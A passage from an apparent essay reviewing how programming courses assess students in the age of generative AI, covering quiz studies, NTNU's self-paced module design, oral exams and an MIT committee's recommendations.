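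Chung found no clear link between how much AI students said they had used and how well they did on the quizzes, and concluded that quizzes can prevent the harm of delegating work to AI. The data can't support that conclusion. With 14 students, a correlation would have to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong link. It also had no comparison group of students who took no quizzes. All but one of the participants were graduate students, who could presumably program already.

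Oral explanations test similar knowledge and are harder to prepare for by memorising an answer. Utah State's weekly interviews about students' code are an example, though their separate effect is unknown. A student can still pass an interview by studying a generated program until they can explain it. An instructor who cares whether students can write code themselves should ask them to change the program on the spot, such as by making the rainfall function report the wettest day.

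*Self-Paced Assessment Approach Combining Robustness Against and Learning with Generative AI* (Sindre and Hansen, 2026) describes a Python course for future science and mathematics teachers at NTNU that replaces the final exam with nine modules. To pass each module, students must score at least 90% on a supervised test and add an approved piece to a personal project, on which they may use AI. They go at their own pace, and need five modules for the lowest passing grade and all nine for an A.

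In surveys over three years, students mostly reported using AI to find errors and suggest ideas. Only 10 of about 110 mentioned having it generate code. An instructor would hope for this result, since students who delegate the project still have to pass the next test. But students described their use in their own words, and some may not have mentioned generating code. Sindre and Hansen didn't measure whether the tests improved learning.

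The short gap between tests is probably the best feature of this design, because students who overestimate what they know find out while they still have time to practise. The Virginia Tech instructors also want earlier and more frequent tests.

MIT's committee considered most of these options. According to Yao, it suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses that forbid it in the main assessment. Instructors then wouldn't need to police homework, which the committee thinks damages trust between students and instructors, and students would have a reason to practise. The committee advises against relying on AI detectors, which can wrongly accuse students, and prefers supervised in-person exams to software that locks down students' computers. Yao's Codeforces results are consistent with this policy but don't show that it would work.

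The committee is wary of relying too much on in-class exams, though. It argues that students would then put less effort into long problem sets and projects, and that a short exam can't measure careful work on a hard problem. It recommends oral exams, portfolios of a semester's work, and assignments followed by a conversation in class. These take more staff time, and the committee raises the question of limiting class sizes. But an occasional oral exam looks manageable. Examining all 442 students in the Virginia Tech course for 15 minutes each would take about 110 hours, or roughly six hours for each of its 18 teaching assistants.
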